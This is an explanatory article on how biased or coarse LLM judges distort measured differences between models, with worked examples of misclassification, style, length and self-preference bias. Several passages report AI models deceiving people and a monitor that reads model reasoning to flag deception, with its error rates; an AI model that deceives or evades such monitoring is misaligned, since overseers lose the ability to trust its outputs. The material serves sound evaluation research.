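# Bias and Coarse Scales in LLM-Judged Comparisons: How They Distort Measured Effects and How to Check and Report Them

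## What an LLM-judged comparison measures

Large language models (LLMs) answer in free text, which is hard to grade by machine. A short program can check whether a model chose option B on a multiple-choice test, but not whether a paragraph of medical advice is misleading. Researchers comparing the honesty or helpfulness of two models therefore often instruct another LLM, called an LLM judge (or judge), to rate the outputs. In an LLM-judged comparison, researchers use a judge to rate outputs from two or more conditions, such as two models, prompts or training methods, and treat the difference in ratings as a difference between the conditions.

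That last step is an inference, and it can fail because the gap in the ratings also reflects the judge's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) warns that some reported improvements may come from judging errors rather than better models.

### How the practice spread

Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text. They are cheap, but the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that they do badly on open-ended tasks. The alternative was to pay people to read and judge the outputs.

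In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called the new approach "LLM-as-a-judge" and tested it systematically for the first time. They compared several judges' verdicts with about 3,000 expert votes on answers to 80 two-part questions, and with votes from a public website where users chose between two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

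LLM judges were adopted quickly. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) reported thousands of related papers by 2025 and argued that use of judges had grown faster than scrutiny of them. Judges are attractive because they are cheap, fast and usable at large scale. For *Reliability without Validity*, one of the larger audits of judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected roughly 541,000 judgments from 21 models in five weeks, which no panel of human raters could do.

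### A study in five steps

Suppose a team has a new training method that should make a model give fewer misleading answers. The team tests the method as follows.

1. It sets up two arms, the conditions under comparison. The control arm is the model without the new training, and the treated arm is the same model with it.
2. It puts the same 500 questions to both and keeps one answer to each, which gives 500 answers per arm.
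3. It sends every answer, together with its question, to a judge with a fixed prompt: "Is this answer misleading? yes or no".
4. It divides the number of yes verdicts in each arm by 500 to get a rate per arm.
5. It subtracts one rate from the other. The result is the measured difference.

In this invented study, 30% of the control answers and 20% of the treated answers are misleading, so the true difference is 10 percentage points. A real team would not know that number because it would see only the judge's verdicts. To keep the arithmetic simple, all counts follow exactly from the rates, with no sampling variation.

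Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, asked a judge whether each utterance in a simulated negotiation or sales talk was deceptive, and used the share of yes verdicts as one of their measures. Their judge also received the true facts of the situation, which judges often lack. They then trained a model to deceive less and reported a 77.6% reduction relative to other instruction-tuned models. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software work, reports as its main result a "deception rate", the share of responses classified as deceptive. Because the judge's verdict is part of that definition, changing the judge can change the rate even when the models stay the same.

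### Three forms of judging

The judge in the invented study rates one output at a time. Its rating is binary, with two possible values; a graded rating, such as a score from 1 to 5, has three or more ordered values. Either kind gives a figure for each arm. Zheng and colleagues warn that single ratings may miss subtle differences between a particular pair of answers, and that the scores are likely to drift if the judge model changes. A team that rated its control arm last year and its treated arm this year, with a newer judge, could not validly compare the two.

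A judge can also compare two outputs directly. It sees the question with one answer from each arm and picks the better one or declares a tie, and the study reports how often each arm wins. If the treated arm wins 60% of the pairs, its answers are more often the less misleading ones, but the win rate doesn't show how many are misleading, because both answers in a pair may be misleading, or neither. The method also scales poorly, since ten models need only ten sets of single ratings but 45 sets of pairwise comparisons to cover every pair.

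In the remaining form, the judge checks an output against a rubric, a term from educational measurement that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) defines for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric-based evaluation, the judge marks each criterion as MET or UNMET independently of the others, or indicates that it cannot assess it. A rubric for misleading answers might have one criterion for whether the answer states a falsehood and another for whether it leaves out a risk that the user needed to know about.

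Splitting the question into separate checks makes the verdict easier to inspect, but small errors accumulate if an output must pass every check. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) calculates that ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs will together pass only about 60% of them (0.95 to the tenth power, if the errors are independent), even though no single check looks faulty. In the same paper's experiment, a set of six handwritten checks and a set of twelve machine-generated checks each caught every flawed report, but the handwritten set passed 95.8% of correct reports and the machine-generated set only 4.2%. Swapping the judge model barely changed either pass rate, so the choice of criteria determined the pass rate.

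### Reliability and validity

The social sciences use two terms, reliability and validity, to describe how ratings can go wrong. Ratings are reliable if the same output, rated again in the same way, gets the same verdict. They are valid if they measure what the study says they measure. According to Chehbouni and colleagues (2025), random error makes ratings unreliable and systematic error makes them invalid.

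A judge can be perfectly reliable, returning the same verdicts on every run, and still be wrong about most answers. Suppose three of ten answers are misleading, and the judge in practice marks an answer as misleading whenever it cites no source. Two of the three misleading answers cite a source, so the judge misses them. Four of the seven sound answers cite none, so it flags them. The judge is right about four of the ten answers, and it reports that 50% are misleading when the true rate is 30%.

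Norman and colleagues describe an extreme case, a judge that always prefers the answer in position A. Its repeatability is perfect, but its verdicts carry no information about which answer is better. In their audit, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed less extreme position bias. Both scored at least 0.95 on repeatability, but position A's share of wins differed from the 50% that an even-handed judge would give by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively.

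*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a wider gap. LLaMA-3-8B scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and gave 97.3% of them the same score each time. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, and were 23 points too high on average. The judge was a small model and the answers came from GPT-2, a very old one, so these figures don't show how well strong judges perform today.

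Stronger models can also have one property without the other. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims and had human annotators confirm which edits made a claim overreach its evidence and which preserved its meaning. They set the cutoffs on seven judges' scores so that verdicts stayed the same under at least 90% of the harmless edits. At those cutoffs, the verdicts changed under only about 32% of the edits that should have changed them.

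Reliability still matters. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges at a common randomness setting agreed with themselves 86% of the time and with each other only 76% of the time. Running a judge several times and averaging the results reduces random error but not systematic error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, concludes that repetition only makes a biased estimate more precise. A study that reports only that its judge's verdicts were stable has therefore not shown that they were unbiased.

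### Sensitivity, specificity and J

Checking validity requires a second rating of the same outputs. This reference rating, which usually comes from people, is the one a study treats as correct for the check. Suppose the team had reference ratings for all 500 control answers. Sorting the answers by the judge's rating and the reference rating gives a two-by-two table.

| Control arm | Reference: misleading | Reference: not misleading | Total |
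|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 120 caught | 35 false alarms | 155 |
| Judge: no | 30 missed | 315 correctly passed | 345 |
| Total | 150 | 350 | 500 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly misleading answers that the judge marks as misleading, here 120 out of 150, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of non-misleading answers that the judge passes, here 315 out of 350, or 0.90. Each uses counts from only one column of the table, so neither depends on how common misleading answers are in the sample.

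Adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1 gives Youden's index, or J, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes as a standard summary of the quality of a test. Here J is 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70. J also equals the share of misleading answers that the judge flags (0.80) minus the share of sound answers that it flags (0.10), so it measures how strongly a yes verdict depends on the truth. A perfect judge has a J of 1. Raw agreement can make an uninformative judge look better than it is. A judge that always answers no agrees with the reference on 70% of the control answers, but its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so its J is 0.

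J does not show the direction of a judge's errors. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 decide whether short science answers contained each of ten required points. It rejected 0.1% of the points that were present and accepted 10.4% of those that were absent, so J is about 0.90 and nearly all the error is on the lenient side. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found the opposite pattern when GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so J is 0.84 and most of the errors are misses.

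In the table, the judge is wrong about 65 of the 500 answers, yet it flags 155 (31%), close to the true rate of 30%, because its 35 false alarms nearly offset its 30 misses. In an arm with fewer misleading answers, these errors would not balance as closely, which would distort the measured difference between the arms.

Published checks often report precision instead of specificity. Precision is the share of the judge's yes verdicts that are correct, here 120 out of 155, or 77%. Unlike specificity, it depends on the true rate. If only 30 of 1,000 answers are misleading, the same judge correctly flags 24 and wrongly flags 97, so only about one flag in five is correct. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a monitor reading the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. On an internal test set, the monitor had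 a precision of 81% and a recall (another name for sensitivity) of 84%. The missing specificity would be the most useful figure at rates this low, because a monitor that wrongly flagged 2.1% of honest responses would produce a rate of 2.1% for a model that never deceived anyone.

### Human ratings as the standard

Every number in the table depends on the human reference ratings, which can also be wrong. Lee and colleagues assume in their method that human raters agree or that an agreed procedure has settled their disagreements. But Chehbouni and colleagues (2025) cite reviews of human evaluation that found vague instructions to raters and no shared definitions of the qualities being assessed.

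The judge may sometimes be more accurate than the human raters it is compared with. When OpenAI compared its grader of factual claims with human reviewers, the two agreed on 75% of claims, and a manual check of the rest suggested that the grader tended to find more real errors than the reviewers did. This result calls for some caution because OpenAI was checking its own tool, but it is plausible for a grader with web access. For a quality like deception, there may be no firmer standard than human or model judgments. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares its monitor with the majority label of human annotators and with other judges, and states that no ground-truth label exists for its responses. A "true rate" in a real study is therefore the rate according to the reference standard, including any errors in that standard.

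### Two threats to the difference

Even a judge with a fairly high J can be wrong about which arm is better, or by how much, because its errors may favour one arm. For example, the new training might also make answers sound more careful, and the judge might be more likely to rate careful-sounding answers as honest. It would then miss a larger share of the misleading answers in the treated arm than in the control arm, and the training would appear to work better than it does. The table above can't show this because it covers only the control arm.

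The rating scale may also be too coarse to register the difference. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) observes that safety evaluations often reduce complicated notions of harm to a verdict of harmful or not. If the training turns seriously misleading answers into mildly misleading ones, a judge that can only label answers as misleading or not may still label them all misleading. The measured difference would then be zero, although users would be better off.

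## How judge errors shrink, inflate or reverse a measured difference

How far a judge's errors distort a difference depends on what they do inside each arm, so the calculation starts with a single arm. The judge's yes verdicts there are either catches, whose share of all answers is sensitivity × true rate, or false alarms, whose share is (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Together they give the rate that the team sees:

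measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

In the control arm of the invented study, this gives 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.31, as in the two-by-two table. In the treated arm, it gives 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.24. The measured fall is therefore 7 points when the true fall is 10, even though the judge has the same error rates in both arms.

### Equal errors shrink the difference

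The same formula can take another form: measured rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate. The first term is a floor, the 10% of answers that this judge would flag even if none were misleading. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms, so is the floor, and it disappears when the team subtracts one rate from the other. What remains is the attenuation formula:

measured difference = J × true difference

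With a J of 0.70, a true difference of 10 points is measured as 7. Lee and colleagues derive the true rate below which a judge overstates and above which it understates, (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). For this judge, it is one third. Both arms have true rates below one third, so the judge overstates both. It overstates the treated arm by 4 points and the other arm by 1, because the treated arm's true rate is further below one third, and this shrinks the measured difference.

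Relative reductions can shrink more than differences in points, because the floor stays in the denominator. The true reduction in the invented study is one third, but the measured fall from 31% to 24% is a reduction of only 23%. The gap is much wider when the problem is rarer. If training cut the true rate from 2% to 1%, this judge would report 11.4% and 10.7%, so a 50% reduction would be measured as about 6%.

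In 1954 the statistician Irwin Bross asked, in *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables*, how classification errors affect the conclusions that researchers draw from the usual significance tests. One of his examples was a mental health survey too large for psychiatrists to examine everyone, so a questionnaire scale with a cutoff had to replace the diagnosis. An LLM judge has much the same role as that questionnaire. Bross showed that estimates built on proportions can be badly biased if researchers ignore the errors, and he examined how much the test loses power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference.

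Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968) give the attenuation formula in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* and credit it to a 1956 paper by Rubin and colleagues. Sampling variation aside, the observed difference has the right direction and is never larger than the real one, as long as the error rates are the same in both groups and errors are less frequent than correct classifications. Gullen and colleagues therefore considered a comparison conservative if it showed a difference despite the errors.

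The judge's errors also reduce statistical power. With true rates of 30% and 20%, the invented study would need about 2.2 times as many answers per arm to detect the difference with this judge as with perfect ratings. A team that bases its sample size on the true effect it hopes for, without allowing for the judge's errors, may well conclude that a training method has no effect when it does.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) points out that equal error also helps companies that test many product changes with the same judge. If J is the same for every change, all the measured effects shrink by the same factor and keep their order. If J varies, they may not keep their order. For example, two teams studying the same 10-point effect with J values of 0.70 and 0.90 would report 7 and 9 points, and a reader might conclude that the second method is better.

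### Unequal errors can do anything

Epidemiologists call misclassification non-differential when the error rates are equal in both arms, and differential when they are not. Differential misclassification can shrink, inflate or reverse the measured difference. In the table below, the control arm is unchanged and only the judge's performance in the treated arm varies.

| Judge in the treated arm | True change | Measured control | Measured treated | Measured change |
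|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in control (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90) | −10 points | 31% | 24% | −7 points |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.60 | −10 points | 31% | 20% | −11 points |
| Specificity falls to 0.80 | −10 points | 31% | 32% | +1 point |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.60, training has no effect | 0 | 31% | 25% | −6 points |

In the second row, training has made misleading answers harder to spot, so the judge misses more of them and slightly overstates the improvement. The extra misses take 4 points off the treated rate, while ordinary attenuation had hidden 3 points of the fall. The result is close to the truth only because these two errors happen to nearly cancel. In the last row, both arms contain 30% misleading answers, so the whole 6-point improvement comes from the judge's errors. A developer trying to make a model less misleading could easily publish that result in good faith.

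The third row shows the opposite case. The treated model might add caveats that the judge misclassifies as evasion. A real 10-point improvement then appears as a slight decline.

The 10-point drop in specificity in the third row moved the result by 8 points, while the 20-point drop in sensitivity in the second row moved it by 4. Specificity had the larger effect because 400 of the 500 treated answers are sound and can produce false positives, while only 100 are misleading and can be missed. Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference*, examined levels of error found in medical screening and traced most of the bias to false positives, particularly to the gap between the two groups' false-positive rates. Specificity is therefore more important to check than sensitivity when failures are rare, as they are in many safety evaluations.

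A drop in the judge's sensitivity matters more when the judge is looking for something common. Schultzberg's example is a customer support agent whose replies a judge marks as correct or not. In the control arm, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so J is 0.85. A change to the system truly raises the share of correct replies by 2.0 points, to 65%. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower for replies written in the new style. The measured effect is then 0.85 × 2.0 − 0.03 × 65 = 1.70 − 1.95 = −0.25 points, so a real gain is measured as a loss. Most checks of a judge would miss a 3-point drop in sensitivity.

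Schultzberg's general formula has the same two parts: J in the control arm times the true difference, plus a distortion that depends on how far sensitivity and specificity shift between the arms. The size of the distortion cannot exceed the larger of the two shifts, which is a useful limit but a loose one for small effects. If a team knows only that neither sensitivity nor specificity shifts by more than 3 points, a measured difference of −0.25 points is compatible with any true difference from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

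### The net-error identity

Equal and unequal error are special cases of a simpler statement. Call an arm's net error its false alarms minus its misses, as a share of all answers in the arm:

net error = (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate) − (1 − sensitivity) × true rate

This is the amount by which the judge overstates the arm's rate. The measured difference is wrong by whatever the two net errors fail to share:

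measured difference − true difference = net error (treated) − net error (control)

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, derives the identity for comparisons between prompts and traces its structure to Bross and to a 1977 paper by Copeland and colleagues. In the control arm of the invented study, 35 false alarms and 30 misses give a net error of 1 point. In the treated arm, with the judge unchanged, 40 false alarms and 20 misses give a net error of 4 points. The 3-point difference between these net errors accounts for the gap between −10 and −7.

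The identity holds exactly for any pattern of errors because it only counts them. It also shows that the measured difference can be wrong even when the measured rate in one arm is exactly right. When sensitivity in the treated arm falls to 0.60, the arm's 40 false alarms and 40 misses cancel, so its measured rate equals the true rate of 20%. The measured difference is still off by one percentage point because of errors in the control arm.

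### Why accuracy and sample size do not protect the result

Studies often defend a judge with a single accuracy figure for all outputs. Accuracy depends on the sum of misses and false alarms, but net error is the difference between them, so accuracy limits the distortion only loosely. An arm's net error cannot exceed its total error. With arms of equal size, the measured difference can therefore be wrong by up to twice the pooled error rate, so a judge that is right 90% of the time could shift a difference by as much as 20 points. Accuracy would have to exceed 95% to guarantee even the direction of a true 10-point difference, and 99% for a 2-point difference.

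Those are worst cases, in which all the errors in one arm run one way and all the errors in the other run the opposite way. Most judges will do better than that, but the accuracy figure doesn't show whether a particular judge does. In the first three rows of the table, the judge's pooled accuracy is 87.5%, 85.5% and 83.5%. A reader would see little difference between those accuracies, yet the measured changes are −7, −11 and +1.

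Yang and Wang (2026) made the same point with a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion*. They generated 10,000 patient records, had three simulated annotators decide whether each record mentioned an adverse event, and then estimated how much a new antibiotic raises the risk of one. The true coefficient was 1.0. The annotators differed as follows.

| Annotator | Errors | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient |
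|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| 2 | Misses 25% of events among patients on the new drug, 1% among the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| 3 | Misses 3% of events among patients on the new drug, 30% among the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The second and third annotators are almost equally accurate, but one makes the drug look far safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. The first annotator is clearly the least accurate, but its estimate is the closest to the truth, though only slightly. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85, so its J is 0.70, the same as in the invented study. Its estimate shrinks to 0.62 rather than 0.70 because the coefficient measures log-odds, and the attenuation formula does not apply directly to log-odds. The simulation uses error patterns chosen to make this point, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

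Collecting more answers does not help either. In the last row of the first table, the training has no effect, but the judge's scores show a fall of 6 points. With 500 answers per arm, a conventional 95% confidence interval for that fall runs from about 0.4 to 11.6 points. With 5,000 per arm it runs from 4.2 to 7.8, and with 50,000 from 5.4 to 6.6. All three intervals exclude the true value of zero, and they move further from it as the sample grows. They account only for random variation in sampling answers, not for the judge's errors.

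Schultzberg reports that in a study of ordinary size, with 1,000 tasks per arm, a true gain of 1.6 points and the same 3-point loss of sensitivity, the measured effect has the wrong sign 58% of the time. A larger sample would increase that share because the estimate converges to a negative value.

Asking the judge again about the same answers achieves less still, because repetition removes little even of the random error in a verdict. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten ratings per item from seven open-weight models. On the balanced part of their benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudges an item once tends to misjudge it again.

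### Does the bias cancel?

Researchers who use one judge for both arms sometimes argue that its bias must cancel in the difference, and they are partly right.

First, it assumes that a judge has one sensitivity and one specificity, but both depend on the outputs being judged as well as on the judge. Suppose the 150 misleading control answers consist of 100 blatant ones, of which the judge catches 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which it catches 60%. It then catches 120 in total, which gives the same sensitivity of 0.80 as before. Now suppose the training halves the number of blatant answers and leaves the subtle ones alone. In the treated arm, the judge catches 45 of the 50 blatant answers and 30 of the 50 subtle ones, so its sensitivity is 0.75. The judge catches each kind at the same rate in both arms, but its overall sensitivity differs because the training changed the mix. As a result, the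 measured fall is 8 points instead of 7.

This can happen even if the judge has no bias about style, and hiding from the judge which arm an answer came from would not prevent it. The gap can grow if the judge also reacts to length, tone or the model family that wrote the answer. Equal error is therefore an assumption about the data, and even careful statistical work sometimes relies on it. When Zhang and Martinez extend their model to estimate treatment effects, for example, they assume that the judge's error rates do not depend on the treatment.

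The argument also assumes that equal error rates produce equal errors, which cancel when one arm's score is subtracted from the other's. This is true only if the two arms have the same true rate. If their true rates differ, the floor cancels but the difference still shrinks, as in the fall from 10 points to 7. Equal error rates do guarantee that a true difference of zero is measured as zero on average and, if J is positive, that a real difference keeps its direction.

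A fallback position is that any remaining bias is conservative. Gullen and colleagues described this reassurance and openly stated the first assumption, on which it depends entirely. People who repeat the reassurance often leave out the assumption.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* includes a test on real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions in four subjects, so an answer key gave their true accuracy. Two judges then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

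| Subject | True difference | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |

In five of the eight comparisons, the measured difference has the wrong sign, although in math the true difference is close to zero. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The judge from Gemma's family showed nearly the same gap, so the gap was not caused by judges favoring models from their own family.

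The two accurate results are no more reassuring. In law, Mistral Large put Gemma's accuracy at 72% and Qwen's at 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. It overstated both by 39 points, so the errors happened to cancel in the difference, but nobody could have known this without the answer key. The other judge, given the same responses, got the direction wrong. The task was hard for the judges, whose J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 across subjects and models. A stronger judge on an easier task should distort less.

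### Numerical scores

With graded ratings, a study compares average scores. Suppose the team had asked for a rating from 0 to 10 of how misleading each answer is, and the true averages were 4.0 in the control arm and 3.0 in the treated arm. If the judge scores every answer one point too high, the measured averages are 5.0 and 4.0. The bias cancels in this case, so the difference is still 1.0.

The judge's error does not cancel if the judge stretches or compresses the scale. If the treated answers are truly one point worse, a judge that uses only the middle of the range, so that each true point moves its score by 0.7, measures a difference of 0.7. A judge that exaggerates differences by half measures 1.5. A judge that scores only the treated answers half a point too low also measures 1.5, because its error adds to the true difference.

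If random noise scatters the judge's scores evenly around the true ones, the average difference remains correct but is harder to detect. When the noise varies as much as the true scores do, the team needs twice as many answers for the same precision. Noise does, however, bias a standardised effect size, which divides the difference by the spread of the scores, because it widens that spread. With this much noise, a 1-point difference and a true spread of 2 points, the effect size falls from 0.50 to 0.35.

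Random errors can cancel out in an average only if scores can be wrong in both directions. An answer that deserves 10 out of 10 can only be scored too low, and one that deserves 0 can only be scored too high, so noise near the ends of a scale pulls average scores toward the middle. Yes/no verdicts are the extreme case because every true value is at one end of the scale, which is why the first simulated annotator's random flips shrank the estimate instead of averaging out.

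The most dangerous error for scores is a shift that differs between groups. Arawjo (2026) found one in real data in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. A panel of six judges from six providers scored 860 essays on four topics by students learning English, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a sample of the essays, the panel's agreement with human raters had a kappa of 0.66, which is conventionally considered substantial (kappa measures agreement beyond chance). A test on the panel's scores found a difference between topics with a p-value of 0.00019, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about twice in 10,000 tries. The human scores for the same essays gave a p-value of 0.47, which is no evidence of a difference. The panel had scored one topic about 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale and another 0.06 points too low, and with 860 essays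 these small errors were enough to produce a statistically significant difference.

Better agreement between judge and humans does not necessarily reduce the risk of false findings. In Arawjo's simulations with graded scores, false findings were most frequent when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers would call almost perfect. Noise hides false differences as well as true ones, so a small shift in a judge's scores between groups shows clearly when the judge has little noise. For binary ratings, higher agreement lowered the risk but did not remove it. One biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

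A shift can also hide a real effect. Arawjo constructed a case in which a new prompt improved written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the judge scored longer feedback higher. The judge's scores fell by 0.08 points, although their agreement with human scores was 0.83.

### Published findings that change with the rater

Social scientists encountered this problem early because they use language models to code interviews and news reports, then compare groups of people or texts. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, agreed with the sociologists on 90.9% of its decisions, but for many of the 19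 codes its errors varied with traits of the person interviewed, such as refugee status or education.

These errors changed the conclusions. According to the experts' codes, refugees were more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their children, and the sex of the eldest child made no clear difference. According to ChatGPT's codes, refugee status made no clear difference, and parents whose eldest child was a boy were more likely to express low ambitions. The model is long out of date and was reading machine translations, so we can infer little about current judges from the size of these errors, but the mechanism does not depend on the model's age. Ashwin and colleagues add that purely random mistakes would still allow correct conclusions in a large sample. For yes/no codes, this holds for the direction of an effect but not its size.

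Yang and Wang repeated the exercise with eight newer models on two published studies. The first was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American schools, where human graders had found an effect of 0.44 on argumentative writing in social studies. All eight models also found a positive and statistically significant effect, but their estimates ran from 0.19 to 0.35, all below the human estimate. Compressed scales or attenuation would produce this pattern, but we cannot tell from the data which was responsible. Closer agreement with the human graders' scores did not reliably bring a model's estimate closer to theirs. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) gave a rather modest estimate, while the largest estimate came from Gemma-3-27B, with a correlation of 0.65.

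The second study tested whether Russian state television credits the country's officials with good economic news more often than it connects them with bad news. Human coders recruited online had found that it does, by about 24 percentage points. Some of the models reproduced this, but two of the eight produced the opposite result. One of those two was Gemma-3-27B, which had come closest to the human estimate in the literacy trial. The human codes may also contain errors here, since deciding whether a report attributes news to officials takes some interpretation, and pairs of raters disagreed on 29% to 66% of the items.

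## Which judge biases favour one side of a comparison

A judge's error rates differ between two arms only if the judge reacts to something that is more common in one of them. Suppose the judge in the invented study is 10 percentage points less likely to flag an answer that has headings and bullet points, whether or not the answer is misleading. In the control arm, 20% of answers have them, and in the treated arm 80% do. The measured rate in the treated arm then drops from 24% to 18%, and the measured improvement grows from 7 points to 13. The additional 6 points are a product:

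added distortion = effect of the feature on the judge's flag rate × difference in the feature's frequency between arms

In this example, the product is −10 points × 0.60 = −6 points. It would be zero if both arms used headings equally often. The formula is exact when the feature shifts the flag rate equally for misleading and sound answers, and a rough guide otherwise. Researchers can estimate the first factor, the feature's effect on the flag rate, by running experiments on judges. The second factor, the difference in how often the arms use the feature, depends on the treatment, so the same judge can bias the comparison in one study but not in another.

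### Bias or merited preference

Judges often choose the longer of two answers, or the one they wrote themselves. That may be bias, but the chosen answer may also be better, and a win rate cannot distinguish the two. To isolate a bias, researchers have to change a feature such as length without changing quality, or change only the information presented with the answer.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies for reducing bias in five judges. To measure the biases, Soumik built pairs of answers for which the right verdict is a tie. In the style pairs, for example, both answers have the same content, but one is plain prose and the other uses markdown headings, bold type and bullet points. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer with the feature being tested, minus the share in which it picks the other answer. The score is 0 for a judge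 with no preference and 1 for a judge that always picks the answer with the feature.

| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Style had the largest effect for four of the five judges. Markdown may be easier to read, in which case people should prefer it too. Two human annotators looked at 30 of the pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. Thirty pairs are too few to show whether the smaller gaps are real, but in the strongest cases most of the preference seems to be bias.

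Many treatments change formatting as a side effect. A prompt that asks for "clear, well-organised answers" will produce more bullet points, and training on examples from chat assistants may do the same. The scores in the table come from pairs with identical content, so they overstate how often formatting decides a verdict when one answer is much better. Style bias is therefore most likely to mislead when the true difference between the arms is small.

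### Length

For the length test, Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the padded versions. GPT-4o was close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answers, but its score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a net margin of six pairs, which could be chance.

A second set of 25 pairs compared a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The longer answer is better in these pairs, and each of the five judges chose it in 88% to 100% of them. A judge that only counted words would also pass this control, so passing it does not show that the judges that favoured padding were responding to anything other than length. Claude Sonnet 4, however, did not favour padding in the first test but still chose the complete answer 96% of the time in this one, so length alone cannot explain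 its verdicts.

Training a model to be less misleading will probably make its answers longer, because caveats and context take up space. A judge biased toward longer answers would then exaggerate the improvement, and one biased toward shorter answers would understate it. But a preference for the longer answer may be partly merited. If the extra sentences state a risk that the control answer left out, the longer answer is less misleading, and a judge that rates it higher is right.

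### The judge's own text and its relatives' text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other sources. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found it in GPT-4 and suggested that it arises because judges favour text they would have been likely to generate themselves. If so, a judge should also favour text from closely related models.

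Raw win rates can exaggerate self-preference because a strong model's answers may be the best ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known correct answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference was justified because their answers were more often right. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge handled badly.

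A judge's apparent preference for its own answers may have little to do with authorship, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may accept anyone's wrong answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples of self-preference in earlier findings remained statistically significant against this baseline.

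Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers need another way to identify equally good answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 questions. Two further models scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the team treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The team counted how often a model chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs in which it had written neither answer.

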